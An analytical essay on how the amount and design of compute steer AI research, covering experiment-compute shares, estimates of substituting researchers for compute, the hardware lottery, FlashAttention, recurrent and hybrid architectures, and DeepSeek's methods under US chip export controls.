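A company behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, because it can learn what works from its competitors. MiniMax's higher share fits this expectation, but Z.ai's share doesn't. MiniMax's share also depends on one video model whose training cost is very uncertain. Without that model family, Denain and Wu put the share at about 12%.

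*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, 2026) gives a more direct measurement from an open developer, the Allen Institute for AI. It reports that experiments, failed runs and other development work took 82.2% of the compute for the Olmo 3 family of models, compared with about 50% reported for earlier projects that concentrated on pre-training. Development therefore went from using about as much compute as the final runs to using 4.6 times as much, though the projects also differed in ways other than date.

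More recent figures for Anthropic don't separate experiments from final training runs. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that the company spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running models for customers. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that its total compute bill was $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and that less than a third of this went to serving customers.

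Some research compute now runs AI systems that do the research. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven work took about 12% of its research and development compute in one week of that month, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). A developer can use the same chips to run experiments or AI researchers, so it has to decide which it needs more.

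### Can researchers replace experiments?

More researchers might make up for a shortage of experiments by designing them better or choosing them more carefully. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well this works. They collected 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, the rental price of chips and the compute each company used. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, s, from how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to labour.

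A company's research compute can be measured in two ways. One treats every FLOP as equally useful, whatever the size of the company's models. The other assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest training runs, so it counts how many such experiments the company can run with its compute.

An example with invented numbers shows why the results differ. Over several years, the price of a FLOP falls tenfold relative to wages. A company's staff grows 2.5-fold, while its research compute and its largest training run both grow 1,000-fold. Research compute per employee rises 400-fold in response to the tenfold change in relative price. Since 10^2.6 is about 400, s is about 2.6, which means compute and researchers are substitutes.

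Counting frontier-sized experiments instead gives the opposite answer from the same history. Each one takes 1,000 times as many operations at a tenth of the price per operation, so it costs 100 times as much relative to wages. The company can still run only as many as before, and the number per employee has fallen 2.5-fold. Since 100^0.2 is about 2.5, the elasticity of substitution, s, is about 0.2, which means that experiments and researchers are complements.

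The actual estimates diverge in the same way:

| Data or method | s, counting FLOP | s, counting frontier-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to predict company wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The main estimate of s is −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If s is zero, extra researchers would contribute nothing without extra experiments.

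Whitfill and Wu describe all these checks as giving qualitatively similar results. But with the alternative calculation of compute prices, the FLOP-based estimate falls to 0.89, which would make compute and researchers complements. Its standard error is 0.10, so it isn't statistically distinguishable from one. The estimate from 2020 onwards is also too imprecise to rule out values below one. These results weaken the case, based on the main estimate of 2.58, for treating compute and researchers as substitutes.

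The estimates based on frontier-sized experiments have a more basic problem. Companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, following a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier-sized experiments a company can run constant. They acknowledge that the estimates could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed much, and the figures for Olmo 3 suggest that it can.

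The assumption also undermines a test between the two approaches. If the FLOP-based approach were right, controlling for training compute shouldn't change its estimate of s, but the estimate falls from 2.58 to −0.10. Under the assumption, however, holding training compute constant also holds research compute constant, so only staff numbers can vary. An estimate near zero then means that staff numbers had little relation to relative prices at a given amount of training compute, which is weak evidence about whether researchers can replace experiments.

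Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, which seems right. The difference matters a lot even for values of s near one. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a case equivalent to s of about 0.83, in which an unlimited supply of extremely capable AI researchers with no extra compute would speed up software progress at most about 30-fold.

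### What the estimates imply for the direction of research

In Acemoglu's formula for relative technology, (Z/L)^(s−1), let Z be research compute and L the number of researchers. If s is 2.58, a tenfold increase in compute per researcher eventually improves tools for using compute 38-fold relative to tools for saving researchers' time. The exact figure is unreliable because the formula assumes that research never gets harder, but the direction of the effect is clear. Laboratories would develop ways to use plentiful compute to make discoveries, such as automated searches through thousands of designs, and would have less reason to reduce the compute that each experiment uses.

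If s is close to zero and researchers need frontier-sized experiments, those experiments are the scarce input. Laboratories would try to learn more from each one or find ways to avoid running them. Scaling laws help because they let researchers predict the results of a large run from small ones. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a laboratory that can rely on trials a thousandth of the frontier size can run 1,000 times as many useful experiments.

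A low s would also affect which algorithms researchers look for. A laboratory that gained many researchers but no chips, perhaps because AI systems had started doing research, would benefit little from more proposals that need large trials. It would do better with methods that small trials can confirm, even if these offered smaller gains.

### How much faster research goes

Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of what leading laboratories spend on research. If those laboratories choose their inputs to minimise costs, 1% more experiment compute raises research effort by about 0.67%. If this ratio also holds for large changes, doubling experiment compute multiplies effort by 1.6, while doubling the number of researchers multiplies it by 1.26. A given amount of effort may produce less progress as good ideas become harder to find.

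A recent dispute about Anthropic concerns how much of its faster progress came from AI assistance and how much from compute. Summarizing a METR study, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation.

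Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI accounts for less than 50% of the acceleration, because the company would also have expanded its research and development compute. He uses Ryan Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this formula, doubling effective labour alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.46, and doubling compute as well raises this to a factor of 2.

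On this account, some of the growth in experiment compute is a response to better research tools, since more productive researchers give a company a reason to buy more chips. Outsiders can't easily check either division of credit. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks.

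### Experiments that could settle the question

Compute, staff and model size all grew together at companies that chose these inputs, so researchers may never be able to separate their effects using historical data. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. If researchers with a tenth of the compute found nearly as many useful improvements, compute would be less of a bottleneck than it appears. They also propose testing how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones, which would show how far researchers can rely on small trials.

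The second kind of test is hard for outsiders, because checking a method at frontier scale takes enough compute for a frontier training run. Assigning budgets at random is also expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI systems in place of human researchers, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If managers expected little from either increase alone but a great deal from both together, that would suggest researchers and compute are complements.

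A short trial that assigned compute budgets at random would miss much of the effect of compute on the direction of research. Researchers who lose most of their chips for three months may run smaller versions of the experiments they had already planned, while those who expect to have few chips for ten years have time to learn different skills and start different lines of work. A trial would need to last long enough for researchers to change what they work on, and its organizers would have to record which ideas researchers chose as well as how many succeeded.

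### Cheaper experiments favour ideas that researchers can test

More compute for experiments speeds up almost every kind of research, but some kinds more than others. For example, two projects might each cost $100,000. One needs $10,000 of researchers' time and $90,000 of compute to test variations of a model. The other needs $90,000 of researchers' time to develop a theory of why a training method becomes unstable, and $10,000 of compute to check it. If the price of compute falls by 90%, the first project costs $19,000 and the second $91,000. The same budget then pays for more than five times as many experimental projects, but only about 1.1 times as many theoretical ones.

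A laboratory that compares costs with expected results will therefore move toward ideas it can test by running them. This effect on the direction of research would occur even if the laboratory never planned a larger training run. It would also make algorithmic progress depend more on hardware, which is consistent with Hanson's observation that the two have improved at similar rates. Theory could keep some of its appeal if it made many large experiments unnecessary, and cheap experiments can also give theorists better data to explain.

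There is little direct evidence of such a shift. The Anthropic researcher interviewed by Air Street Press says that academics follow a question because it is interesting, while a company cares whether the answer will improve its models. Commercial pressure could explain that difference even if the price of compute had not changed.

AI systems may strengthen the preference for ideas that are easy to test. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making a finished model run faster, and less with new model designs, which take a lot of resources to check. Progress could then come in spurts. If training depends on two processes that use equal compute, and AI improves only one of them, total compute can fall by at most half. Further progress would have to come from the process that is harder to test. But they also consider mathematical results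 easy to check, so AI could make some theoretical work easier too.

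## How the design of chips favours some algorithms

Chips do some kinds of calculation far faster than others, so a laboratory that buys more chips gains more capacity for those kinds. The kind of chips available can therefore steer research, as well as the amount of compute. A method that suits the chips on sale is cheaper to test and train than one that needs the same number of operations but uses operations the chips do more slowly.

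### What graphics processors do well

Graphics processing units (GPUs) carry out thousands of simple operations at once. This helps only when the operations don't depend on one another's results. The chip also has to reuse each number many times, because fetching a number from main memory takes much longer than multiplying it.

Multiplying large matrices (grids of numbers) meets both conditions. Suppose a chip can do 400 operations in the time it takes to fetch one number, and a layer of a neural network has a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters. To apply the layer to one token, the chip fetches nearly 17 million parameters and does only two operations with each, a multiplication and an addition, so it runs at about 0.5% of full speed. If it applies the layer to 4,096 tokens together, it does about 2,700 operations for each number it moves, and memory no longer slows it down.

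A recurrent network such as an LSTM has to process the tokens of a passage one at a time, because its state after each token depends on its state after the previous one. A passage of 4,096 tokens therefore takes 4,096 sequential steps. Developers can train on many passages in parallel, which allows more computation for each parameter fetched from memory, but the steps within each passage still have to run in order.

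A Transformer avoids this during training. Developers already have the whole passage, so the chip can compare every token with all the earlier ones in a few large matrix multiplications. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the passage's length, but GPUs do this kind of arithmetic quickly. The advantage largely disappears when a trained Transformer generates text, because it also produces one token at a time.

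Speed on GPUs doesn't explain the Transformer's whole lead over the LSTM, which also appeared when Gundlach and colleagues counted operations instead of time.

### The hardware lottery and the bitter lesson

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then at Google, coined the title phrase for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example of an idea that lost for a long time was neural networks. Researchers had backpropagation, the standard way to train these networks, by the 1980s at the latest, and applied it to deep image-recognition networks in 1989. But ordinary processors handled matrix multiplication badly, and the field did not accept that deep networks worked until about 2012.

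Manufacturers developed GPUs for video games and film animation, and researchers began to train neural networks on them in the 2000s. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

The success of neural networks after GPUs arrived is fairly good evidence that hardware can decide which ideas succeed, because neural network researchers did not cause GPUs to arrive, just as British inventors did not cause the blockade of Southern cotton. It is mostly evidence of an effect on adoption, since the main methods already existed. Large collections of labelled images also became available in those years, so it is hard to say how much of the delay in neural networks' success was due to hardware alone.

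Hooker's more recent example is weaker. Capsule networks, an image-recognition design from 2017, were designed to better handle rotated objects and the way parts make up a whole. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and Google's AI chips. This shows that an unusual design is slow to test, but not that capsule networks would have beaten other designs on different hardware. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know how an idea would have fared on other chips.

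She expected the problem to get worse as manufacturers specialised. A new generation of chips cost $30–80 million and took two to three years to develop, so a manufacturer needed a use that would last. The safest choice was to build for models that already had paying customers. On the blog of SIGARCH, a society of computer architects, Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind describe the resulting loop, in which chips favour certain algorithms, those algorithms come to dominate, and manufacturers then build chips that favour them even more.

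Researchers can also use this loop deliberately. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they develop algorithms for chips that aren't yet widely available, which would help create a market for those chips. When chips and algorithms influence each other, however, a match between them doesn't show which came first.

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is about the amount of compute. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that general methods that use growing compute have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. In 1997 a program that relied on massive search defeated the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. Go followed the same course 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton wrote that built-in knowledge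 always helped at first, but later stopped improving results and even held back progress.

Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" argues that most AI researchers worked as if their compute would stay constant, although far more would arrive in slightly longer than a typical project takes. They chose methods that suited the compute they had when they should have started on methods that would do better with more. If this is right, expected compute had little effect on what most researchers looked for in the decades the essay covers, and compute-heavy methods won only once the compute had arrived. The essay may itself have strengthened the effect since then by persuading people to plan for more compute. However, its evidence is a set of well-known successes, and it doesn't count the compute-heavy methods that failed.

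Both writers have since qualified the idea that greater scale will keep bringing better results. In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked whether large language models are an example of the bitter lesson. Sutton answered that they use massive computation but also build in a great deal of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the lesson. He also called the lesson an observation about 70 years of history that need not hold for the next 70.

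In the talk *Adaption Labs* (2026), Hooker said that making models larger is no longer the most rewarding use of compute because the present architecture is close to the limit of its performance. She predicted that no leading laboratory would make its models four times larger again unless someone found a new architecture. Her evidence was that small models increasingly beat much larger ones on a public leaderboard. A member of the audience pointed out that part of that improvement comes from distillation. Hooker also has a commercial interest in the claim. *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million* (Kahn, 2026) describes her company as a bet on smaller models.

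### Two algorithms reshaped to fit the chip

*FlashAttention* (Tri Dao and colleagues, 2022) changed how GPUs calculate attention without changing the result. In the standard method, the chip computes a score for every pair of tokens, writes the scores to its large but slow main memory and reads them back. For a passage of 8,192 tokens, a single attention head (one of many that run in parallel) produces about 67 million scores, and moving them can take longer than the arithmetic.

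Dao and colleagues divided the calculation into blocks small enough to fit in the fast on-chip memory. This was difficult because attention converts the scores into weights that add up to one, which seems to require all the scores at once. FlashAttention keeps a running total and corrects its partial results as each block comes in, so the chip never has to store the full grid. According to *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025), memory use then grows in proportion to the length of the passage instead of its square.

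On GPT-2, this made the attention calculation 7.6 times as fast as the standard implementation. The gain for a whole model is smaller because attention is only part of the work. If attention took half the running time, the model would run about 1.8 times as fast.

Other researchers had been looking for approximations to attention that need fewer operations. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) observes that exact attention can now run at speeds competitive with the approximate methods. FlashAttention fixed attention's worst problem on GPUs, so Transformer users had less reason to replace attention. This fix is the kind of local improvement that Atkinson and Stiglitz described.

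Low-precision training represents numbers with fewer bits. Shorter numbers take less time to move, and a chip of a given size can multiply more of them at once, but they are less precise. In one common 16-bit format, the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so an update that should raise a parameter from 1 to 1.001 is lost to rounding. Developers therefore apply small updates to a more precise copy of the parameters and use short numbers for the large matrix multiplications.

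On Nvidia's H100 chip, the third version of FlashAttention reaches up to 740 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and nearly 1,200 trillion with 8-bit numbers, about 1.6 times as many, according to *Not All Attention Is Equal*. These are top speeds for attention alone, so they don't show how much cheaper it is to train a model with 8-bit numbers. Low precision can also make training fail, and *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* analyses such failures in models that use FlashAttention.

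Some algorithms work less well than others with short numbers. LMSYS (2025), summarising a report by the Chinese developer MiniMax, notes that linear attention, which needs less computation than standard attention, is far more sensitive to precision. Chips built for ever shorter numbers therefore give standard attention a further advantage.

### Recurrent networks that train in parallel

If recurrent networks lost only because they had to work step by step, a version that trains in parallel should do much better. Researchers found that they could build one by simplifying how the state changes. In a linear recurrence, the state h after token t is

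h(t) = a(t) × h(t−1) + b(t)

where a(t) determines how much of the old state to keep and b(t) is what the new token adds. Two such steps combine into one of the same form:

h(2) = a(2)a(1) × h(0) + [a(2)b(1) + b(2)]

When two steps of a recurrent network can be combined into one, a chip can combine many pairs at the same time, then pairs of the results, and so on. A passage of 4,096 tokens then takes 12 rounds instead of 4,096 steps. The method fails for an LSTM because it applies a nonlinear function to its state at every step, so two steps don't reduce to one.

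Mamba, a family of such models, is an example of what researchers may give up to suit the chip. Mamba-2 (2024) restricted a(t) to a single number for each part of the state so that the recurrence could be rewritten as matrix multiplication, which GPUs do on dedicated circuits. Training became faster, but the model could represent less. It couldn't track whether a string of bits contained an odd or even number of ones.

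Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, restored some of what was lost. They started from the opposite problem. When a recurrent model writes text, a chip's arithmetic units are mostly idle while the chip fetches the model's state from memory. Mamba-3 uses this idle capacity to do up to four times as many operations per token in about the same time. At 1.5 billion parameters, its average accuracy on standard tests was 2.2 percentage points above a Transformer's and 1.9 above Mamba-2's.

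The largest comparison of purely recurrent models with Transformers tested xLSTM, a successor to the LSTM. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) trained 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, using up to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP for a single run. For the same number of operations, xLSTM reached a lower loss than a Llama 2-style Transformer at every scale they tested. They suggest that xLSTM needs less compute to process the sequence, which leaves more for a larger model. The team includes Sepp Hochreiter, a co-inventor of the LSTM, and researchers at a company that develops xLSTM. The Transformer they used was a 2023 design without mixture-of-experts, and a low average loss can hide weaknesses at particular tasks.

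Recall is one such weakness. A Transformer keeps a record of every earlier token, while a recurrent network must fit everything into a state of fixed size. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) had small models recall one bit from a long list. The Transformer was almost always right, but the recurrent model got worse as the list grew. When the models had to track a long series of changes to a variable, the recurrent model did well and the Transformer failed. A hybrid with both kinds of layer did well at both tasks.

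Merrill and colleagues then tested a hybrid at larger scale by replacing three quarters of the attention layers in Olmo 3, an open Transformer with 7 billion parameters, with a recurrent type called Gated DeltaNet. The two models trained at about the same speed on nearly the same recipe. The hybrid matched Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with 49% fewer. These savings correspond to compute-equivalent gains of about 1.5 and 2. After a further stage of training, the hybrid scored higher in every main category of tests, though it remained slightly behind on two of four additional benchmarks.

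It is less clear whether the advantage grows with scale. Merrill and colleagues extrapolate from models of up to a billion parameters. They project that a hybrid would need 1.3 times fewer tokens than a Transformer at 1 billion parameters and 1.9 times fewer at 70 billion. A purely recurrent model would need more data than the Transformer at 1 billion parameters but about 1.7 times less at 70 billion. But the measured exponents of the scaling laws don't differ reliably. If the exponents are equal, the coefficients for data imply that the hybrid would need about 1.8 times fewer tokens at every scale, other things being equal.

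Commercial developers disagree about whether to move away from full attention. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) lists Qwen3.5, Gemma 4, gpt-oss and Kimi K3 as models that keep full attention in only a minority of their layers. Some use recurrent or linear layers for the rest, while others use attention limited to a short distance back. Mamba and similar models without full attention have stayed below 15 billion parameters. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) reports that hybrids reached a lower loss than pure Transformers for the same compute, and that designs with seven linear layers for each full-attention layer did well at large budgets.

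MiniMax, by contrast, used linear attention in its M1 model but returned to full attention in all 62 layers of M2 (Raschka, *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*). MiniMax (2025) explained that efficient alternatives couldn't yet definitively beat full attention in a commercial system. Some obstacles were practical, such as reusing earlier computation when a user continues a conversation. But VentureBeat reports that the company also found severe reasoning problems in the alternatives at larger scale, especially when a model had to connect clues from different parts of a long document. The type of linear layer may explain part of the difference from Olmo Hybrid, since simpler types can't track changes to a variable the way Gated DeltaNet can.

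### Was the earlier gap partly neglect?

The dates suggest some neglect of recurrent networks. Merrill and colleagues trace the idea of making these networks parallel through linear updates to work that began in 2017, the year the Transformer appeared. DeltaNet, the basis of the layers in Olmo Hybrid, dates from 2021, but large models using its successor appeared only in 2025. If more researchers had worked on recurrent networks, they would probably have closed some of the gap sooner.

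But DeltaNet also lacked a practical way to train on GPUs until researchers found one in 2024. That delay fits the hardware lottery better than simple neglect, since the idea became useful once someone rewrote it for the chip. The successful networks are also new inventions, so their results don't show that the LSTM of 2017 would have kept up with the Transformer if people had tuned it better.

Recurrent layers also seem limited in what they can do alone. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves that even exponentially more linear layers would barely make up for missing full-attention layers. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that in existing hybrids, linear layers help determine what information the full-attention layers retrieve. More effort on recurrent networks would probably have led to hybrids earlier, rather than to a field without attention.

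Researchers also had more reason to return to recurrence once memory became a bottleneck. Developers now run models on much longer texts, and an attention layer uses more memory with every token. In Olmo 3's configuration, one memory-saving attention layer uses 128 megabytes for a text of about 32,000 tokens, while a Gated DeltaNet layer uses about one megabyte for a text of any length. The price effect in Acemoglu's model would predict this change in incentives for complementary inputs.

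### Did research become narrower?

The hardware lottery implies that researchers will tend to crowd into methods that suit the dominant chips. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) looked for signs of this in arXiv preprints, using the papers' language to measure how varied their topics were, and citations and joint work to track influence. It found that diversity had stagnated in recent years. Research involving companies was less varied than academic research but more influential, and company researchers specialised in deep learning methods that need a lot of data and compute.

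A finding that diversity has stagnated is weaker than a finding that it has fallen, and neither would identify the cause. Companies may have chosen these methods because they had the chips, or bought the chips because the methods worked. They may also have hired people who already specialised in deep learning. The study predates the boom in large language models, so it can't show whether diversity has fallen since.

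A causal test could follow Hanlon's study of cotton patents. Researchers would sort papers by whether their methods benefit from a new chip feature, such as circuits for 8-bit numbers, and check whether the group that benefits grew after the feature arrived. Manufacturers now design such features for popular methods, so the test would work best with a feature added for another purpose. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

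The opposite explanation is that researchers converged on deep learning because it works better. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg set out this view on the SIGARCH blog, although they also worry about a monoculture. On this view, deep learning succeeded because it scales best, and shared hardware lets everyone benefit from each improvement. Vision, speech and language researchers did start from different methods and arrive at similar ones, but they all used the same kind of chip, so their convergence is consistent with both explanations.

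Comparisons at an equal number of operations are more informative because they remove the advantage of running faster on a GPU. The Transformer's lead over the LSTM on that measure favours the second reading. The hybrids give some support to the first, because they suggest that the field had settled on a design that more recurrence could improve.

These gains differ greatly in size, however. The move from LSTMs to Transformers saved an estimated factor of 352 by 2023, while Olmo Hybrid saves at most a factor of two over a pure Transformer. Judging by the alternatives developed and tested so far, the field has lost little by concentrating on Transformers compared with what it gained. This comparison excludes methods that would need a different kind of chip, where Hooker expects the largest losses and there is the least evidence.

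## What researchers do when compute or data is short

If a growing supply of compute steers research, a shortage should too. Researchers who can't easily replace the compute they lack should look for methods that save it, as inventors looked for ways to save energy in the 1970s. The evidence on experiments suggests a rival prediction, that a shortage will slow all research because laboratories can test fewer ideas.

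Both predictions can be right, since one is about the direction of research and the other is about its speed. Suppose a laboratory makes 100 useful discoveries a year, 20 of which save compute. After losing half its chips, it makes 60 a year, 30 of which save compute. Research has slowed by 40%, but the compute-saving share has risen from 20% to 50%. If only 12 of the 60 saved compute, the share would still be 20%, and research would have slowed without changing direction. As with the cotton patents, a convincing test needs a shortage that researchers didn't cause and a measure of how they divided their work before and after it.

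### How DeepSeek trained V3 on restricted chips

The US controls on exports of advanced chips to China, which began in October 2022, caused something close to such a shortage. Chinese developers could still buy the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower links between the chips in a machine. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the links were slowed from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of these chips. The company had designed a network that could connect 16,384 chips, but policy and regulatory constraints limited it to just over 2,000.

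According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the full training took 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost about $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. That figure excludes earlier research and trial runs, so the model cost much more to develop.

One of the methods behind V3, multi-head latent attention, saves memory when the model generates text. To relate a new token to earlier ones, a Transformer keeps two lists of numbers for each earlier token in every attention head. The key helps determine how relevant the token is, and the value holds the information it contributes. Together these make up the KV cache. Latent attention stores a single short list, c, from which the model can rebuild the keys and values for all the heads in a layer:

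c = W₁ × h, keys = W₂ × c, values = W₃ × c

Here h is the layer's representation of the token, and W₁, W₂ and W₃ are matrices learned in training. A small extra key records the token's position. V3 needs about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. For a text of 100,000 tokens, that is 7 gigabytes instead of 52.

V3 is also a sparse mixture-of-experts model. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Training on one token takes about 250 billion operations, roughly a tenth of what the dense Llama model needs.

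DeepSeek did most of V3's matrix multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles their speed compared with 16-bit ones. 8-bit numbers cover a narrow range, so when many values share a scale, one unusually large value can take away most of the others' precision. DeepSeek limited this problem by giving each small group of numbers its own scale. DeepSeek's H800 chips also keep only about 14 bits when they add up 8-bit products, and in one test with sums of 4,096 products the error reached nearly 2%. To reduce this error, DeepSeek moved the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. In trials with two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit training.

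### Did the export controls cause these methods?

Sanderson and colleagues cite a remark by DeepSeek's chief executive that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. Some of DeepSeek's engineering follows from the slower links between its H800 chips. A common way to train a large model is to split every layer across several chips, which then have to exchange results constantly. DeepSeek avoided this in training because the links were too slow.

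The main methods have a longer history, however, and much of it lies outside China.

| Method in V3 | Reported saving | Earlier related work |
|---|---|---|
| Latent attention | 70 KB of memory per token, against 516 KB for Llama 3.1 405B | Multi-query attention (2019) |
| Sparse mixture-of-experts | 250 billion operations per token, against 2,448 billion | Mixture-of-experts language models (2017) |
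| 8-bit training | Up to twice the speed in most matrix multiplications | Nvidia's own 8-bit training software |
| Predicting several tokens at once | Text generation 1.8 times as fast | Gloeckle and colleagues (2024) |
| Node-limited routing | At most 4 transfers between machines per token, instead of 8 | Device-limited routing in DeepSeek-V2 |

Export controls do not readily explain node-limited routing, although Zhao and colleagues present it as a response to the H800's design. V3 sends each token to eight specialised experts, which may sit in eight different machines. Links between machines are slow, so DeepSeek restricted each token to experts in at most four machines and used the faster links inside a machine to pass it on. This method saves traffic between machines, whereas the controls slowed the links inside them. An H800 can send data in one direction about four times as fast within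 a machine as between machines. For an unrestricted H100 with the same network, the ratio would be about nine, so the method would be at least as attractive there. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek later dropped the four-machine limit and reorganised how it spreads the work across chips.

Developers outside China had reasons to want the same savings. Zhao and colleagues report that each year, language models' memory needs have grown more than tenfold, while the capacity of fast memory has grown by less than 50%. A company with plenty of chips also benefits from cheaper training and operation, because it can use the savings to build a better model.

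DeepSeek's training runs were still large enough to benefit from sparse experts, which work best at scale. The export controls hadn't completely cut off the supply of chips. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) reports that major Chinese companies were still obtaining controlled chips, and that Tencent trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s, which the rules then allowed.

The controls probably influenced how DeepSeek adapted these methods to its hardware and how hard it worked on them, but they are much less likely to have caused the methods. DeepSeek's record also has no comparison group, since nobody knows what the company would have worked on with 16,000 unrestricted chips.

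### Measuring the change in research

Jin and colleagues come closer to a proper test because they look at a whole field. They classify AI preprints from 2022 to 2025 by whether the titles and abstracts deal with saving resources, for instance by compressing models, training them with less compute or running them on phones. For each topic, they subtract the American count from the Chinese count and compare the difference with its level just before the controls of October 2022. The difference grew, which they interpret as a shift in China's relative emphasis.

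Jin and colleagues compare the number of efficiency papers from each country, not their share of all AI papers, so the gap can grow even if neither country shifts its research toward efficiency. Suppose China and the United States each publish 1,000 AI papers, 100 of them on efficiency. If China later publishes 2,000 and the United States 1,200, and a tenth are still about efficiency, the gap in efficiency papers goes from zero to 80. Jin and colleagues show that Chinese AI research did grow quickly relative to American research in these years. Dividing by each country's total number of AI papers would remove this problem.

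The timing also makes it hard to isolate the effect of the controls. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after them, and interest in running and adapting large models rose everywhere. Several of the topics, such as fine-tuning a model by changing only a few parameters, would have become more popular anyway. They may have grown more in China because its developers were releasing many open models that others could adapt. The data start only in 2022, which leaves little time before the controls to check for an existing trend.

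Jin and colleagues found a sharper response in software. Around four US policy announcements, copying of language-model code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, rose by 0.143 copies per project per week in China and 0.012 in the United States. They inferred the country from the time of day, which is a rough guide. They also measured which software people used, which is weak evidence of what people were trying to invent.

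Better evidence on export controls comes from an older rule unrelated to AI. In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied restrictions that the United States placed in 2007 on exports to China of products with possible military uses. Officials had planned to restrict 77 product categories but dropped 18 after a review. Liu and colleagues could therefore compare Chinese companies that had imported restricted products with companies that had imported only the dropped ones. The review considered military usefulness, so the two groups of products weren't identical, but this is still a much better comparison than China against the United States.

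The affected companies' imports of the restricted products from all foreign suppliers fell by 55%. Their research spending rose by 49% and their patent applications by 41%. Applications related to the restricted products rose by 65%, while others rose by 42%. Invention therefore increased in both categories and shifted only modestly toward the restricted products. By contrast, Chinese suppliers of those products more than quadrupled their related patent applications, while their other applications didn't rise significantly.

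In this case, an outside shock was followed by a measured change in the direction of invention, which counts against the idea that losing an input must slow invention. But the suppliers were inventing ways to make the scarce product, not ways to use less of it. The equivalent in AI would be a surge in Chinese chip design. If chip design is the more profitable response to a chip shortage, it could even draw engineers away from work on efficient algorithms.

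Sanctions can also reduce invention. *Technological Decoupling* (Cao, De Nicola and colleagues, 2024) found that US sanctions in a technology field lowered the patent output of Chinese companies with American collaborators and of American companies with Chinese collaborators. A research partner may be harder to replace than a component. Losing access to frontier chips is somewhat like losing both, because researchers use the chips to train models and to find out which ideas work.

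### The rule of November 2026

Until recently, Chinese companies could avoid part of the shortage by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. BIS (2026), the agency that administers US export controls, says a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to keep companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a licence if a data centre uses them to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. Exporters also need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American buyers.

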